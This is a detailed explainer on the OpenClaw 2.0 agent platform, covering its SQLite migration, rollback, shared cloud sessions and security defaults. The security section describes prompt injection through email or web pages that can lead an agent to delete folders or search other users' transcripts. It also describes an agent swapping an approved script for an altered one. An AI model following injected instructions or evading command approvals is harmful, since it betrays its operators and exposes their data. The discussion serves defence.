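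According to OpenClaw's *SQLite maintenance and session migration*, the repair tool, Doctor, now handles empty transcripts with backup copies beside them, transcripts missing from the index, and multiple files identified as the same session. These cases are specific enough that users had probably run into them.

### What SQLite does differently

SQLite groups changes into transactions. Either every change in a transaction takes effect or none does, so OpenClaw can add a message and update the session's details together, and a power failure can't save one change without the other.

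SQLite also supports indexes, so it can find the 20 most recent sessions without reading the rest. This alone did not make long lists fast. OpenClaw describes several other changes in 2.0 that speed up session lists on Gateways with many sessions.

OpenClaw also turns on SQLite's write-ahead log. SQLite first writes each change to a second file, whose name ends in `-wal`, and later copies it into the main file in a step called a checkpoint. This lets the browser app read a history while the agent is adding to it. But the newest messages may exist only in the `-wal` file, so a copy of just the main `.sqlite` file from a running Gateway may lack them. Even copying both files can produce a corrupt backup if done while a transaction is in progress, according to SQLite's documentation.

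OpenClaw's developers accepted a small risk in return for speed by choosing a setting called NORMAL. According to SQLite's documentation, this setting doesn't force the log onto the disk after every transaction. A power cut could therefore erase the user's last message or two, but it should not damage the database.

### One database per agent and one shared database

OpenClaw's plan for the move, *Database-First State Refactor*, gives each agent its own database for its sessions, transcripts and memory index. A shared database holds what the whole Gateway needs, such as the list of agents, device pairings and scheduled jobs. This split keeps an agent with a huge history from slowing down writes to the shared data. Settings stay in the file `openclaw.json`, which people can still edit by hand.

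OpenClaw now identifies a transcript by its agent ID and session ID. Previously, it could use the file's path, which might stop working when the user moved to a new computer or changed their user name. Doctor still has to handle old backups that contain paths from another machine.

The plan also forbids the running program from reading the old files. Only Doctor may read them, and only to import them. Letting OpenClaw read both formats for a few months would have made the upgrade gentler, but there would have been no sure way to tell which was right whenever a file and the database disagreed. With the stricter rule, users have to migrate once, and afterwards there is only one current copy.

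ClawBeat's *Biggest design mistake I made when we moved OpenClaw to SQLite* (2026) quotes a 26 September post in which Steinberger called "using sync db" the biggest design mistake of the move. With synchronous calls, a program waits for each database operation to finish before it does anything else. Node.js normally runs a program's JavaScript on a single thread, so one slow query can hold up every conversation on the Gateway. Later versions do much of the database work in separate workers, according to OpenClaw's *Integrity, troubleshooting, and recovery*.

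### Preparing for the upgrade

The usual advice, given in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026), is to make a verified backup before upgrading. OpenClaw's migration instructions include the command for this, `openclaw backup create --verify`. But according to OpenClaw's *Rollback and recovery*, the archive it creates omits the old JSONL transcripts, even when nothing is still writing to them. Someone who follows the instructions therefore has a verified backup that lacks the conversations the upgrade is about to move.

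To include them, the user should stop the Gateway and take a snapshot of the disk or virtual machine. On a personal computer, copying the whole `.openclaw` folder, along with any workspaces stored elsewhere, should also work. The copy must not use hard links, which are second names for the same file. Some backup tools create them to save space, but Doctor will not migrate a transcript that has one. The copy contains passwords and keys, so it needs the same protection as the original folder.

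The migration needs a lot of disk space because the old files, a temporary database and the new database exist at the same time. OpenClaw gives no fixed figure and warns that the new database can be larger than the old files. Someone with 5 GB of transcripts should probably have at least 10 GB free for the migration, plus 5 GB if the backup is on the same disk. If the system keeps temporary files on a separate volume, that volume needs space too.

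People who upgrade now from a version before 2.0 may also need to install an intermediate version first. Recent versions of OpenClaw can no longer import some older files, including Microsoft Teams conversations and Telegram's record of message topics. Anyone who needs this data should install version 2026.9.5, run its migrations, and then upgrade to the newest version. Doctor warns about the Teams files but no longer checks for the Telegram ones, so Telegram users won't get a warning.

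People who installed 2026.7.1 with version 11 of the package manager pnpm have to start the update by hand. OpenClaw tells them to run `pnpm add -g openclaw@latest` once. That command installed 2.0 in August, but today it would skip the intermediate version, so people who need the old Teams or Telegram data should replace `latest` with `2026.9.5`.

### The upgrade, in order

1. Preview the update with `openclaw update --dry-run`, and note roughly how many sessions each agent has.
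2. Stop the Gateway with `openclaw gateway stop`, then make the full copy described above.
3. Run `openclaw update`. If this restarts the Gateway, stop it again.
4. Run `openclaw doctor --fix` to import anything the updater has not already moved.
5. Run `openclaw doctor --session-sqlite inspect --session-sqlite-all-agents` and compare the number of sessions with the earlier count.
6. Start the Gateway with `openclaw gateway start` and open a few old conversations, including a long one.
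7. Create a new backup with `openclaw backup create --verify`.

The fourth step was originally required. OpenClaw's earlier instructions describe a Gateway that does not start if it finds old session files, and prints the Doctor command to run. This was safer than starting with an empty history, which users could easily have mistaken for data loss. Current versions of the Gateway migrate the files automatically at startup, but running Doctor first lets users see any problems before the agent starts running again.

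Before importing old sessions, current versions of Doctor copy the transcripts into a temporary database and make any repairs there, so the originals remain untouched. Doctor then imports the sessions, checks that the messages have arrived, and only then moves the original files into an archive. It also writes a manifest recording where each file came from and where it went. Users should not edit, move or tidy up the archived files, because Doctor checks their details before restoring them and may reject a file that has changed.

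The `validate` command compares old files with the database, so after a successful import it may find no old files to compare and report nothing. To check the import, the user should instead run `inspect`, which counts what is in the database.

OpenClaw imports completed device pairings, but not pending pairing requests or the bootstrap codes that let a new device make its first connection. Anyone who was waiting for approval to message the agent will have to ask again.

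Unlike the backup made before the upgrade, the one in the last step includes the conversations, stored as compact snapshots of the databases. OpenClaw can check a snapshot before it is needed and will not restore one over existing data. The archive doesn't contain the program, so the user should also write down the version number. A complete recovery needs the settings file, the shared database and every agent's database from the same moment, because combining an old shared database with a newer agent database can make them inconsistent. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* lists full backups among the October release's additions.

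### Returning to an older version

A user who wants to go back to 2026.7.1 has to restore the old transcripts before installing it, because the older version doesn't know about the archive. With the Gateway stopped, the command is:

`openclaw doctor --session-sqlite restore --session-sqlite-all-agents`

This moves the archived files back to their original places. If another file is already there, Doctor reports a conflict and leaves that file alone. Doctor doesn't delete the SQLite databases, so newer sessions remain on the disk, but 2026.7.1 cannot show them.

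Suppose a user plans a trip to Lisbon in a session on 12 August and upgrades on 31 August. The user adds to the Lisbon session on 5 September, starts a session about a tax return on 8 September, and goes back to 2026.7.1 on 10 September. The user writes a few more messages in the Lisbon session and then decides to upgrade again.

| | In 2.0 | Back in 2026.7.1 | After upgrading again |
|---|---|---|---|
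| Lisbon messages from 12 August | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Lisbon messages from 5 September | Visible | Missing | Visible |
| Tax session from 8 September | Visible | Missing | Visible |
| Lisbon messages written after going back | Not yet written | Visible | May need manual recovery |

In the second row, the Lisbon session comes back but ends at 31 August, because the restored file is the one Doctor archived that day. The last row is the most awkward because the file and the database now contain different continuations of the same conversation, and Doctor may set the file aside with a warning instead of merging them. While using the older version, it is safer to start new sessions than to continue old ones.

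Restoring transcripts does not restore the rest of the installation, because credentials, pairings and other records have also moved. On a Mac, versions that read only JSON cannot use the migrated records of remote connections. The older version may also reject a settings file that a newer one has changed. In that case, the user must restore the full copy from before the upgrade, together with the version that made it. This discards all changes made since the upgrade, so the user should first save a separate copy of the current data. If automatic updates are on, setting `OPENCLAW_NO_AUTO_UPDATE=1` for the Gateway stops it from immediately reinstalling the newer version.

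Restoring JSONL files doesn't help when going back from one OpenClaw version that uses SQLite to another, since both use databases. Each database has a schema, which defines its tables and columns, and a schema version number. OpenClaw's *Database schemas* explains that OpenClaw can move a database to a newer schema but never back, and that older versions won't open it afterward. When the Gateway finds a database that is too new, it exits with status 78 so that the Linux service doesn't keep restarting it. Changing the version number by hand doesn't undo the migration. The user needs either a version that supports the schema or a backup from before the change. People who mainly want fewer surprises may prefer to stay on an older version that still receives fixes.

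### Deleting the original files

The archived originals take up about as much space as they did before the upgrade. Version 2026.8.2 added the command `openclaw update cleanup` to remove them. Adding `--dry-run` shows what it would delete. The actual cleanup runs only while the Gateway is stopped, and it leaves the current history and the user's own backups alone.

Cleanup is permanent. If the user in the example had run it on 9 September, the restore command could not have brought back even the messages from 12 August. The user could have gone back only by using the copy from before the upgrade. There is little reason to hurry unless the disk is nearly full. A few weeks of normal use gives the user time to notice a missing conversation, which Doctor can sometimes recover from the originals.

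### Faults in the migration

OpenClaw fixed two serious faults in 2.0 itself. Pull request #132844 prevents what its title calls "WAL split-brain cleanup corruption". "Split brain" usually means that two parts of a system are working from different versions of the same data. Here, one process may have removed or replaced the write-ahead log (WAL) while another was still using the old one, which could lose changes or damage the database.

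The other fix, #131331, addresses a bug where OpenClaw could accept a schema newer than it supported when reopening an agent database. This might happen if an update migrated the database while an older Gateway was still running. The older Gateway could then write records that didn't fit the new tables.

The developers probably found both faults very late. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in the order people open them, and the highest numbers in the 2.0 notes are only a little above 133,200. At the rate people were opening them that summer, both fixes date from roughly the last week before the release. It is reassuring that the faults did not ship, but the timing suggests that the new storage had little time to stabilize.

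OpenClaw says 2.0 includes fixes for migration problems with the memory index, which agents use to find what they have stored. Conflicts had stopped the Gateway from starting, and the migration had become disproportionately slow as the index grew.

The update broke some existing installations, although Rudolph wrote that the team had taken extra time to avoid this. Version 2026.8.2 stopped updates from reporting success when the session migration was incomplete. It also fixed a bug where Doctor kept the databases open after finishing the migration, which prevented the Gateway from starting.

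Version 2026.9.1 followed with 41 bug fixes in the two parts of its notes about preserving data through updates and repairing older data. Among the problems that OpenClaw fixed:

- Transcript migration could stop because the same event appeared twice in the old files, even though the copies were identical.
- A rejected repair of databases with schema 17 could leave some of its changes in place. Doctor now undoes the whole attempt.
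- An interrupted migration could leave shared credentials missing. Doctor can now restore them from verified archived copies.
- One malformed scheduled job could prevent the Gateway from starting. Doctor now sets that job aside and keeps the valid ones.

Many of these fixes are listed with links to problem reports and thanks to named people, so the failures probably happened on real installations. OpenClaw does not report how many users they affected. Most of the listed faults seem to have stopped the agent from starting or left data in the wrong place, rather than permanently destroying conversations. Keeping the original files was probably the most useful decision in the migration, because it let later versions retry the import.

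### Recovering from a failed update

When an update fails, the user should keep the Gateway stopped and leave the archived files where they are. If the failure happened during the session import, `openclaw doctor --session-sqlite recover` restores and checks the files from the failed attempt. It can also prepare a problem report for the developers, leaving out conversations and secrets.

The same command helps with a damaged database. Doctor examines a temporary copy, so the inspection cannot make the damage worse. It can repair some broken indexes in place. For other confirmed corruption, it renames the database and its log files together, adding `.corrupt` and the time to their names. The user can then restore a backup and keep the damaged files in case someone can recover more from them.

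Current versions can also return to the previous version automatically after some failed updates, but they restore the databases only if the Gateway was stopped when the updater saved them, the new version never started, and nothing else has written to them since. Otherwise, restoring the saved databases could erase new messages. If the databases have changed in a way the older version can't use, the updater won't roll back. It shows the message `state-migrated-no-rollback` and leaves the databases as they are.

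These protections take effect one update late, because the version already installed runs the update. Someone who moves from 2026.7.1 to a November release still relies on July's updater for that first step. Version 2026.9.2 cannot safely install a release with a newer schema, because it tries to reopen the shared database after the new version has migrated it. Doctor now detects this, stops before changing anything, and gives the user commands for updating by hand.

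After a clean shutdown, later versions of OpenClaw save the results of the last full database check in a small file. At the next start, they can skip the check if the database file looks unchanged and the last full check is no more than seven days old. This makes restarts faster, but it can miss damage that doesn't change the file's size or timestamps, such as damage from a disk fault. Doctor's normal migration checks also don't compare every index with its table. Before a major update on an old or unreliable disk, it is worth adding `--full-integrity-check` to the Doctor command, although a large database will take longer to migrate.

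## Sharing live work with other people

While building OpenClaw 2.0, the project's team gave its agents more and more of the work, and people began wanting to share tasks or hand them over. Rudolph writes that OpenClaw had no way to bring in a colleague without losing what the agent already knew. Suppose a developer called Ines has spent a morning with an agent working out why a booking website shows the wrong times. The agent has read the code, ruled out two explanations and learned from Ines that the mobile app must stay as it is. If her colleague Viktor took over in a new session, he would have to explain all this again or paste in a summary that might leave out something important.

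The team's solution was the shared cloud session, which combines two features that also work separately: several people can use one session, and its commands and file edits can run on another machine. According to OpenClaw's *Cloud Sessions*, the Gateway keeps the transcript no matter where the work runs. Viktor opens the same session on the same Gateway, so his first message follows Ines's last one and the model receives the same history. In a very long session, that history may be a compacted summary, so he should repeat any important instructions.

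Rudolph reports that the team now develops OpenClaw itself this way, adding colleagues to tasks in progress or passing whole tasks on to them.

OpenClaw can tell Ines and Viktor apart only if they sign in separately. People who use the same token or password share one identity, including its name and preferences. Each team member therefore needs a personal sign-in, for example through Cloudflare Access or Tailscale Serve, which can identify people before they reach the Gateway.

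### Choosing who can take part

OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode*, which describes the software as of early December 2026, lists four access settings for a session:

- **Shared** lets other signed-in people take part directly, as far as their roles allow.
- **Read-only** lets them follow the conversation.
- **Suggest** lets them propose messages for someone else to accept.
- **Draft** keeps the session out of other people's sidebars until its creator publishes it. Administrators can still see it.

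All four kinds of access were in the August release. They help colleagues organise their work but are not a security boundary.

If Ines accepts a suggestion from Viktor, the agent receives it as her message and acts with her access. Viktor's name appears only in a "Suggested by" label. Ines should read a suggestion as carefully as a command she is about to type herself.

If the agent starts other sessions from a draft session to handle parts of the job, those also begin as drafts. Publishing the main session does not publish them, so Viktor might be able to read that a subagent checked the time-zone code but be unable to open the session where it did so.

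Changing a session to Draft doesn't stop a reply that someone else has already started. Removing that person from the session stops the reply and any commands and subagents it started, but the partial text stays in the conversation.

OpenClaw warns that since version 2026.9.2, agents with session tools can by default read and search other agents' conversations, including other users' transcripts on a shared Gateway. Operators who don't want this have to restrict it explicitly.

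### Creator, owner and participants

Each session has a creator, an owner and a list of participants. The creator never changes. The owner is the person or agent currently responsible for the work, like the assignee of a GitHub issue. The creator is the first owner, and anyone with write access who can see the session can reassign ownership. Agents can also reassign it if their tool policy allows it.

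A session's participants are the people and agents who have sent it input, but not people who only watched. OpenClaw normally records up to 32 of them. The participant list shows that Viktor contributed but may not show which words were his, because OpenClaw can merge several people's messages into one turn.

All three records were in the August release. Since version 2026.9.2, the menu for assigning an owner has also included registered people who are offline or have never owned a session. Before that, Ines might not have found Viktor in the menu if he was new to the team and had already gone home.

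Solid pictures in the Control UI show who owns a session, and ringed or translucent ones show who is connected or watching. When several people have the same session open, they can see what the others are typing before it is sent. OpenClaw does not save this preview or give it to the model, but if someone pastes a password into the message box by mistake, colleagues may see it before it can be deleted.

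People with read access to the Gateway can open a card showing how long a colleague has been connected, their reported time zone and when OpenClaw last detected activity from them. OpenClaw counts typing, sending a message and opening another session as activity. Someone reading a long report may look inactive, so managers can't rely on the card as a timesheet.

### Mentioning colleagues and publishing a session

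Version 2026.9.2 added a way to notify a colleague. Ines types `@` and selects Viktor from the list to send him a notification. Typing his name without selecting it doesn't notify him.

As of December, the position of the name also matters. A message that starts with a colleague's name, such as "@Viktor, please check the tests", is addressed to Viktor, so the agent doesn't respond but reads it as background on its next turn. "Please check the tests. cc @Viktor" is a request to the agent that also notifies Viktor.

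In September, mentions disappeared when the Gateway restarted, and they never gave anyone access to a session. They now survive restarts and last up to seven days. For some roles, a mention from the creator or an administrator also invites the mentioned person to the session.

The current version also lets a session's creator or an administrator make its transcript public, a feature the August release notes don't list. Once one of them turns on Public access, anyone with the session's normal address can read the transcript without signing in. Readers see the conversation, shared images, saved widgets and summaries of the agent's steps, but they can't see the full tool results or the model's reasoning, or download files.

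Public access also covers messages that people add later. If Ines publishes a session to show a customer one answer, and then uses that session to discuss with Viktor what to charge, the customer can read that discussion too. Turning off public access closes the page but does not remove copies people have already made. Turning it on again reopens the page at the same address, to everyone who still has it. Copying the text into an email is a safer way to share a single answer.

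Beam, a plugin included in the August release, can continuously copy active Claude Code or Codex sessions from a developer's own computer to a team Gateway. According to OpenClaw, colleagues can then follow the sessions almost live without access to that computer. Viktor could use the copy to watch a session, but not to take over the original.

### Choosing where the work runs

Sharing a session doesn't require a cloud machine. The work can run in three places:

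| | Main machine | Paired computer | Cloud worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | The computer running the Gateway | Another computer the team already has | A temporary rented machine |
| Access needed to send work there | No extra access | Write access | Administrator access |
| Best suited to | Everyday sessions | Spare Macs and existing servers | Long jobs or many jobs at once |
| If it goes offline | The Gateway is unavailable | The session waits for it to return | The next message can start a replacement |

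The main machine is the simplest choice for a small team if it stays on. A paired computer is convenient when the team has better hardware elsewhere, but someone has to pair it and allow it to host sessions. By default it can run up to one OpenClaw job per processor core, and the team can run each session in a container. Users can also pick "Auto" to have OpenClaw choose a computer that isn't busy.

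Ines's laptop would be a poor choice for work she plans to hand over. If she closes it on Friday, Viktor can read the session, but the agent can't continue until the laptop is open again. He can choose "Continue on Gateway…", but this discards any changes on the laptop that OpenClaw had not yet copied back. A cloud worker avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's laptop.

The August release supported all three places. OpenClaw noted at the time that the worker program it sent to paired computers lacked the component for fully interactive terminals. Programs that need someone to type at a live terminal might therefore not work on those computers.

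By default, the Gateway makes the model calls even when the work runs on a remote machine, so that machine never receives the model provider's credentials. OpenClaw's tools for web search, memory and messaging also run on the Gateway, while commands and file edits run on the remote machine. With Codex, the agent also stays on the Gateway, and only its commands and file operations go to the remote machine.

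### Setting up a cloud worker

OpenClaw rents cloud machines through Crabbox, a command-line program that works with AWS, Hetzner and other providers. An administrator needs an account with a supported provider and a profile that describes the machine. OpenClaw's *Cloud Workers* requires Crabbox 0.83.2 or newer.

Setup has become easier since the summer. In early August, OpenClaw told administrators to install Crabbox themselves, and the Gateway reached the worker through an SSH tunnel. The August release replaced the tunnel with a connection from the worker to the Gateway. Current versions can also install Crabbox and suggest a profile when none exists. The suggested profile uses a small Linux machine that runs for at most four hours and shuts down after 45 minutes without activity.

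The worker has to reach the Gateway over the internet, so OpenClaw won't rent a machine if the Gateway has only its default local address. The administrator must first give the Gateway a public HTTPS address, usually through a proxy. This is a substantial change for someone who has kept OpenClaw on a private machine, and may be a good reason to use a paired computer on the same network instead.

On AWS, OpenClaw also rejects machines with an attached instance role, because the role would let the agent and other programs on the machine use the team's AWS account.

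OpenClaw's *Dispatching a cloud session* lists three conditions for the Cloud option to appear: the user is an administrator, at least one profile exists, and the chosen agent program supports cloud work. OpenClaw's own agent and Codex both do. However, the August notes list a change that lets "team operators use administrator-provisioned cloud runners", which may mean that users no longer need to be administrators. Teams should test this with an ordinary account before promising everyone cloud sessions.

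### One session from repository to pull request

Ines, an administrator, opens New Session, selects the booking website's GitHub repository, chooses Cloud and describes the problem. OpenClaw rents a machine, downloads the repository and installs the software the project needs. It holds her message until the machine is ready, which can take several minutes the first time. Later sessions can start from a saved image of the machine.

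The agent then edits the code and runs tests on the worker, while Ines follows the conversation in her browser. If she notices a mistake, she can't steer OpenClaw's own agent as she could in an ordinary browser session, so her correction waits until the turn ends. If the agent is clearly going the wrong way, she should press Stop and then send the correction.

After each completed turn, the Gateway copies back the changed files, a step OpenClaw calls reconciliation. Just before the August release, OpenClaw described this as returning the changes to a separate working copy on the Gateway. By 10 September, sessions started directly from GitHub no longer needed that copy. For these sessions, the Gateway instead keeps a checkpoint of the changed files and records which version of the repository they belong to. A replacement worker downloads that version and restores the changes.

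A session can also start from a folder on the Gateway. The worker receives a copy of the folder when it starts, but not files added afterwards. If Ines adds a missing test file an hour later, she has to stop the worker and start another before the agent can use it.

A person and the agent may also edit separate copies of the same file. For example, Viktor might edit `calendar.js` in the Gateway's working copy while the agent edits it on the worker. According to OpenClaw, if the changes conflict, the Gateway keeps Viktor's version, applies the agent's other changes and reports the conflict in the conversation. The notice includes Git commands for viewing or using the agent's version. Viktor should look at that version before continuing, because the agent's changes to other files may depend on it.

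When the fix is ready, the agent can push it to GitHub from the worker, or Ines can publish a pull request from the Control UI. To continue on the main machine, she chooses "Move session…" and selects the Gateway. Moving preserves the changed files but not the history of unpushed commits, so the agent should first push any commits worth keeping.

Ines can then choose "Stop cloud worker…". OpenClaw copies back the final changes and asks the provider to remove the machine. The provider may take longer to finish, and charges can continue until it does.

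### What can go wrong in the cloud

If the machine fails to start, the first message remains unsent. Retry checks whether the original machine is still being prepared before requesting another, so a user who retries early shouldn't end up paying for two. If the failed machine still needs cleaning up, the user has to stop it first.

Losing the machine during a turn does more damage. The Gateway still has every complete message it saved, but file changes made since the last reconciliation may be lost. Because reconciliation happens at the end of a turn, an agent that works for three hours in a single turn could lose three hours of edits. It is safer to divide the job into shorter turns or have the agent push its commits as it goes.

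The four-hour limit in the suggested profile makes this more likely because it is counted from when OpenClaw requests the machine, not from when the agent begins work. An administrator can set a longer lifetime for longer jobs if the Crabbox account allows it.

Moving a session also interrupts any turn in progress, and OpenClaw never repeats that turn automatically. The agent may already have sent an email or changed a database, and repeating the turn could do so again. The user should check what the agent finished before resending the request.

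Before archiving or deleting a session, OpenClaw copies the files back and stops the worker. If either step fails, it keeps the session. An administrator can force the machine's removal, but any work not yet copied back will be lost. OpenClaw warns about low disk space on the worker but doesn't stop the agent, so someone has to act on the warning.

### Handing the session to Viktor

On Friday afternoon, the agent has found the fault but has not finished fixing it, and Ines is about to go on holiday. She opens the session menu, chooses "Assign to…" and selects Viktor, who has write access but is not an administrator. On Monday he opens the session and asks the agent to continue. The worker shut down over the weekend after copying its files back, so his message starts a new one.

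Viktor is now the owner, but under the rules that OpenClaw documents in early December, he doesn't control everything:

| | Ines, the creator | Viktor, the new owner |
|---|---|---|
| Can stop the agent's work | Yes | Yes |
| Can archive or restore the session | Yes | No |
| Can change access or make the transcript public | Yes | No |
| Personal instructions the agent follows | No longer hers | His, even when Ines writes |
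| Model account | Hers stays selected | He can select his own |

Viktor cannot archive the session when the fix is finished. Assigned owners used to have this right, but OpenClaw now reserves it for the creator and administrators. He also cannot change who may read the session. According to the August release notes, "owners or administrators" controlled access, but under the current rules the creator keeps that control after a handover.

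Keeping sharing under Ines's control makes sense because she may have written things in the session that she didn't want to publish. It is less clear why Viktor shouldn't archive a task that is now his responsibility. If Ines leaves the company, an administrator has to manage sharing and archive the task.

Assigning a session to someone else doesn't change the model account it uses, which can cost the person who created it money. Version 2026.9.2 let people on a shared Gateway connect their own accounts. If Ines has set one as her default, OpenClaw selects it when she creates the session and keeps using it after the session is assigned to Viktor. His requests therefore use her subscription allowance or API credit while she is on holiday. Resetting or forking the conversation doesn't change the account either.

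This can cost Ines money if she uses Claude, because OpenClaw on a shared Gateway accepts only an API key for personal Anthropic accounts, not a Claude subscription token. OpenAI accounts can use either an API key or a ChatGPT sign-in. Even where a subscription covers the requests, its terms may not allow a colleague to use it.

Viktor should open the model menu, expand "Account" and select his own account before sending his first message. Ines cannot fix this by clearing her default, because the default applies only to new sessions. She could revoke the credential with the provider, but this might interrupt the work. With some agent programs, OpenClaw can then fall back on a shared account for the same provider, but with Claude's command-line tool it cannot, so the next request would fail.

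Viktor's personal instructions also take effect when he becomes the owner. If he has told his agent to answer in Czech, Ines may get a Czech answer when she sends a message from her holiday. The agent still treats the message as hers and uses her permissions. Personal instructions are not private, so neither Ines nor Viktor should include a password in them.

When the agent commits the finished fix, both names may appear publicly as co-authors on GitHub. This is the default for people with verified GitHub accounts, and each can turn it off in their profile.

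## Limiting what the agent can reach

Ines can hand her session to Viktor because the company trusts both of them with its code. OpenClaw's security depends on this kind of trust. Its *Security trust model* draws one trust boundary around each Gateway, for either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. OpenClaw does not promise to protect team members from one another.

In practice, everyone who can message an agent shares the powers of its tools. If the agent can read a customer database, anyone who can message it on Slack can get that data by asking. Anyone who can edit the files in `.openclaw` counts as a trusted operator, because those files determine what the agent may do. A session ID offers no protection, because it only identifies which conversation a message belongs to and doesn't establish that the sender is allowed to take part. People who don't trust each other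 need separate Gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

### The order of defence

According to OpenClaw, most failures happen because someone messages the agent and it does what they ask, not because of a clever attack. The operator should therefore first decide who may talk to the agent, through pairing or a list of approved senders. The operator should then limit where it may act: which groups it answers in, which tools it has, whether those tools run in a sandbox, and what it may do on paired devices. Finally, the operator should assume that someone will manage to manipulate the model, and make sure that this can do little damage.

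A model can't be talked into using a tool it doesn't have, but a system prompt that tells it to ignore suspicious requests may work a thousand times and then fail. Controlling who may write to the agent is not enough either, because an agent that reads email or web pages takes in text from people nobody approved. That text can contain a prompt injection, an instruction that the model follows although its user never gave it.

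OpenClaw does not treat prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it bypasses authentication, a policy or the sandbox, and it closes reports that don't show such a bypass. It also rejects reports that depend on hostile users sharing one Gateway, and reports that one operator can read another's sessions.

These rules are reasonable for sorting bug reports, since no patch can guarantee that a model will never follow malicious instructions. But they also keep some failures out of public vulnerability lists. If instructions in an email cause an agent with default settings to delete a folder, OpenClaw has worked as designed, and the project would close the report. Someone who judges the software by its published flaws will therefore miss the kind of failure that the project considers most common.

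### What OpenClaw 2.0 changed

The August release added a permission mode to each session. OpenClaw describes four:

| Mode and its label in the Control UI | Access to files | Who reviews commands |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only ("Read only") | Can read the session's folder | Nobody, because OpenClaw blocks all commands |
| Guarded ("Ask me") | Can read and change the session's folder | A person, unless the command is on an approved list |
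| Workspace ("Auto-review") | Can read and change the session's folder | A language model, which can allow it, refuse it or ask a person |
| Full ("Full access") | No limit, unless a sandbox or required folder sets one | Nobody |

Only administrators can choose full access. In a read-only session, the model doesn't receive OpenClaw's tools for editing files, so it cannot call them. The modes give less complete control over agent programs with their own tools, such as Codex, because these programs may keep those tools and apply their own permission checks.

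According to OpenClaw, existing sessions without a mode keep the rules they had before the upgrade, so someone who upgraded in August and continued an old session may have no more protection than before.

A reusable approval can now cover just one exact command in one folder. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw checks that the script has not changed since someone reviewed it, so an agent cannot get a harmless script approved and then run an altered version under the same approval. The check does not cover everything the script may load, such as a library that changes later. For a recurring job, the user can approve a command once, see how often the job has used that approval, and revoke it before the next run.

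Version 2.0 also lets an agent ask the user for a password or key without seeing it, so a prompt injection can't make the model repeat it. The user enters the secret in a masked field and can edit the destination it will be sent to. When a command later sends a request to that destination, OpenClaw inserts the secret in transit.

This works only for secrets that the user stores as Protected. Commands can print or send the other kind, which OpenClaw calls Agent-readable. Protected secrets work only in encrypted web requests from commands on the Gateway's computer, and only if the program making the request follows OpenClaw's proxy settings. They don't work in containers or on remote machines. OpenClaw doesn't encrypt stored secrets of either kind, so anyone who can read its data folder can read them.

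Administrators can now give people roles that limit what they may do on a shared Gateway. A role can require a guest's sessions to run in a sandbox, with a separate sandbox for each guest. But if a guest's session starts further sessions, OpenClaw doesn't guarantee the same separation for those. The project describes roles as limits on collaboration within a trusted team, so they don't make it safe to invite a stranger.

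Removing a device, or pairing it again, now cancels its old access. By default, the Gateway can automatically approve a new node on a private network after logging in to it over SSH and checking that it holds the matching device key. Operators who want to approve every device themselves have to set `gateway.nodes.pairing.sshVerify` to `false` and leave the separate option for approving whole address ranges unset.

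OpenClaw now shows the access that a plugin from outside the project requests before installation, and asks for approval again if an update requests more. Bundled plugins skip this review, and plugins that were already enabled keep their access. The review is based on what the plugin requests, so it cannot confirm that the code does only what it declares.

### Defaults that remain

A new personal installation still runs the agent's commands directly on the user's computer, without a sandbox or approval prompts. OpenClaw says the lack of prompts is intentional for a single trusted operator. This is more convenient, because otherwise someone would have to be there to approve every command. But it also means the agent can usually do anything the user could do from a terminal, including reading and deleting private documents.

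The agent can also change some of OpenClaw's own settings. Under the default, full access, OpenClaw applies permitted changes without approval, while in more restricted modes a person must approve them. The agent can also create scheduled jobs that continue after the conversation ends, so a prompt injection might have effects long afterward.

The setting `tools.exec.mode` controls commands on the host for the whole installation. OpenClaw offers five values:

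- `deny` blocks all commands.
- `allowlist` runs approved commands and silently refuses the rest.
- `ask` runs approved commands and asks a person about others.
- `auto` lets a reviewer decide about eligible commands that are not on the list.
- `full` runs commands without the usual checks.

For someone working with the agent at a desk, `ask` is a sensible choice. It suits overnight jobs less well because nobody is there to answer. For those, `allowlist` at least fails predictably. `openclaw exec-policy show` displays the policy actually in force, which is worth checking after any change.

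### How far an agent can read

Soon after 2.0, OpenClaw widened another default. Agents have tools for listing, reading and searching sessions, and for sending messages to them. In February, OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* described how these tools could expose one person's transcripts to another on a shared agent. OpenClaw treated this as a flaw and fixed it with a narrower default. It has since widened the default twice:

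| Version | Sessions an unsandboxed agent can reach by default |
|---|---|
| 2026.2.15 | The current session and those it started |
| 2026.8.2 | All sessions of the same agent |
| 2026.9.2 | All sessions of all agents on the Gateway |

The last of these was still the default in late October. OpenClaw now closes reports about it without action, on the grounds that everyone on a Gateway trusts everyone else.

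The February advisory also rated the risk as low for people who run a single agent or trust everyone who uses it, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. The wider reach is useful for someone who lives alone and runs one agent, because the agent can look up what it agreed with the user last month. But it also increases the harm a prompt injection can do, because a hostile web page that takes over one session can now use it to search all the others. Two parents who each have a separate conversation with the agent may also be surprised, because the setting that separates their context doesn't stop the agent from searching both conversations.

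An operator can limit which sessions an agent can reach by setting `tools.sessions.visibility`. The value `agent` covers all sessions of one agent, including those of other people who use it. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, `tree` covers the current session and those it started, but an agent's main session can still reach all of that agent's sessions. Direct messages continue the main session by default, so `tree` would do little for a typical Telegram user. Only `self` limits the main session to its own history.

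To let one agent ask another for help without reading the other's conversations, an operator can list the permitted recipients under `tools.agentToAgent.send` and keep visibility at `agent` or below. The first agent then receives only the reply.

### Checking an installation

The command `openclaw security audit` looks for risky combinations of settings. As of late November, OpenClaw's *Security CLI* lists dozens of checks. The audit warns, for example, if several people's direct messages share one session, or if a sender list relies on display names that anyone can change. It also warns if a model with 300 billion parameters or fewer has web tools but no sandbox, presumably because smaller models are easier to manipulate.

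Some of the audit's checks detect precautions that do not work. The audit reports when an operator has removed the tools for writing and editing files but left the agent able to run commands, which can also write files. It also reports when someone has configured Docker but forgotten to turn on the sandbox.

Adding `--fix` makes only a few repairs. It restricts open group chats to approved senders and tightens permissions on sensitive files. It does not change passwords, disable tools, remove plugins, turn on the sandbox or make an exposed Gateway private. This caution is sensible because changing any of these automatically could break a working installation, but it means an installation may still be unsafe after `--fix` succeeds.

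The `--deep` flag also checks the running Gateway and lets plugins add their own checks. Operators can hide findings they have accepted, but the report always shows that some are hidden.

### Running tools in a Docker sandbox

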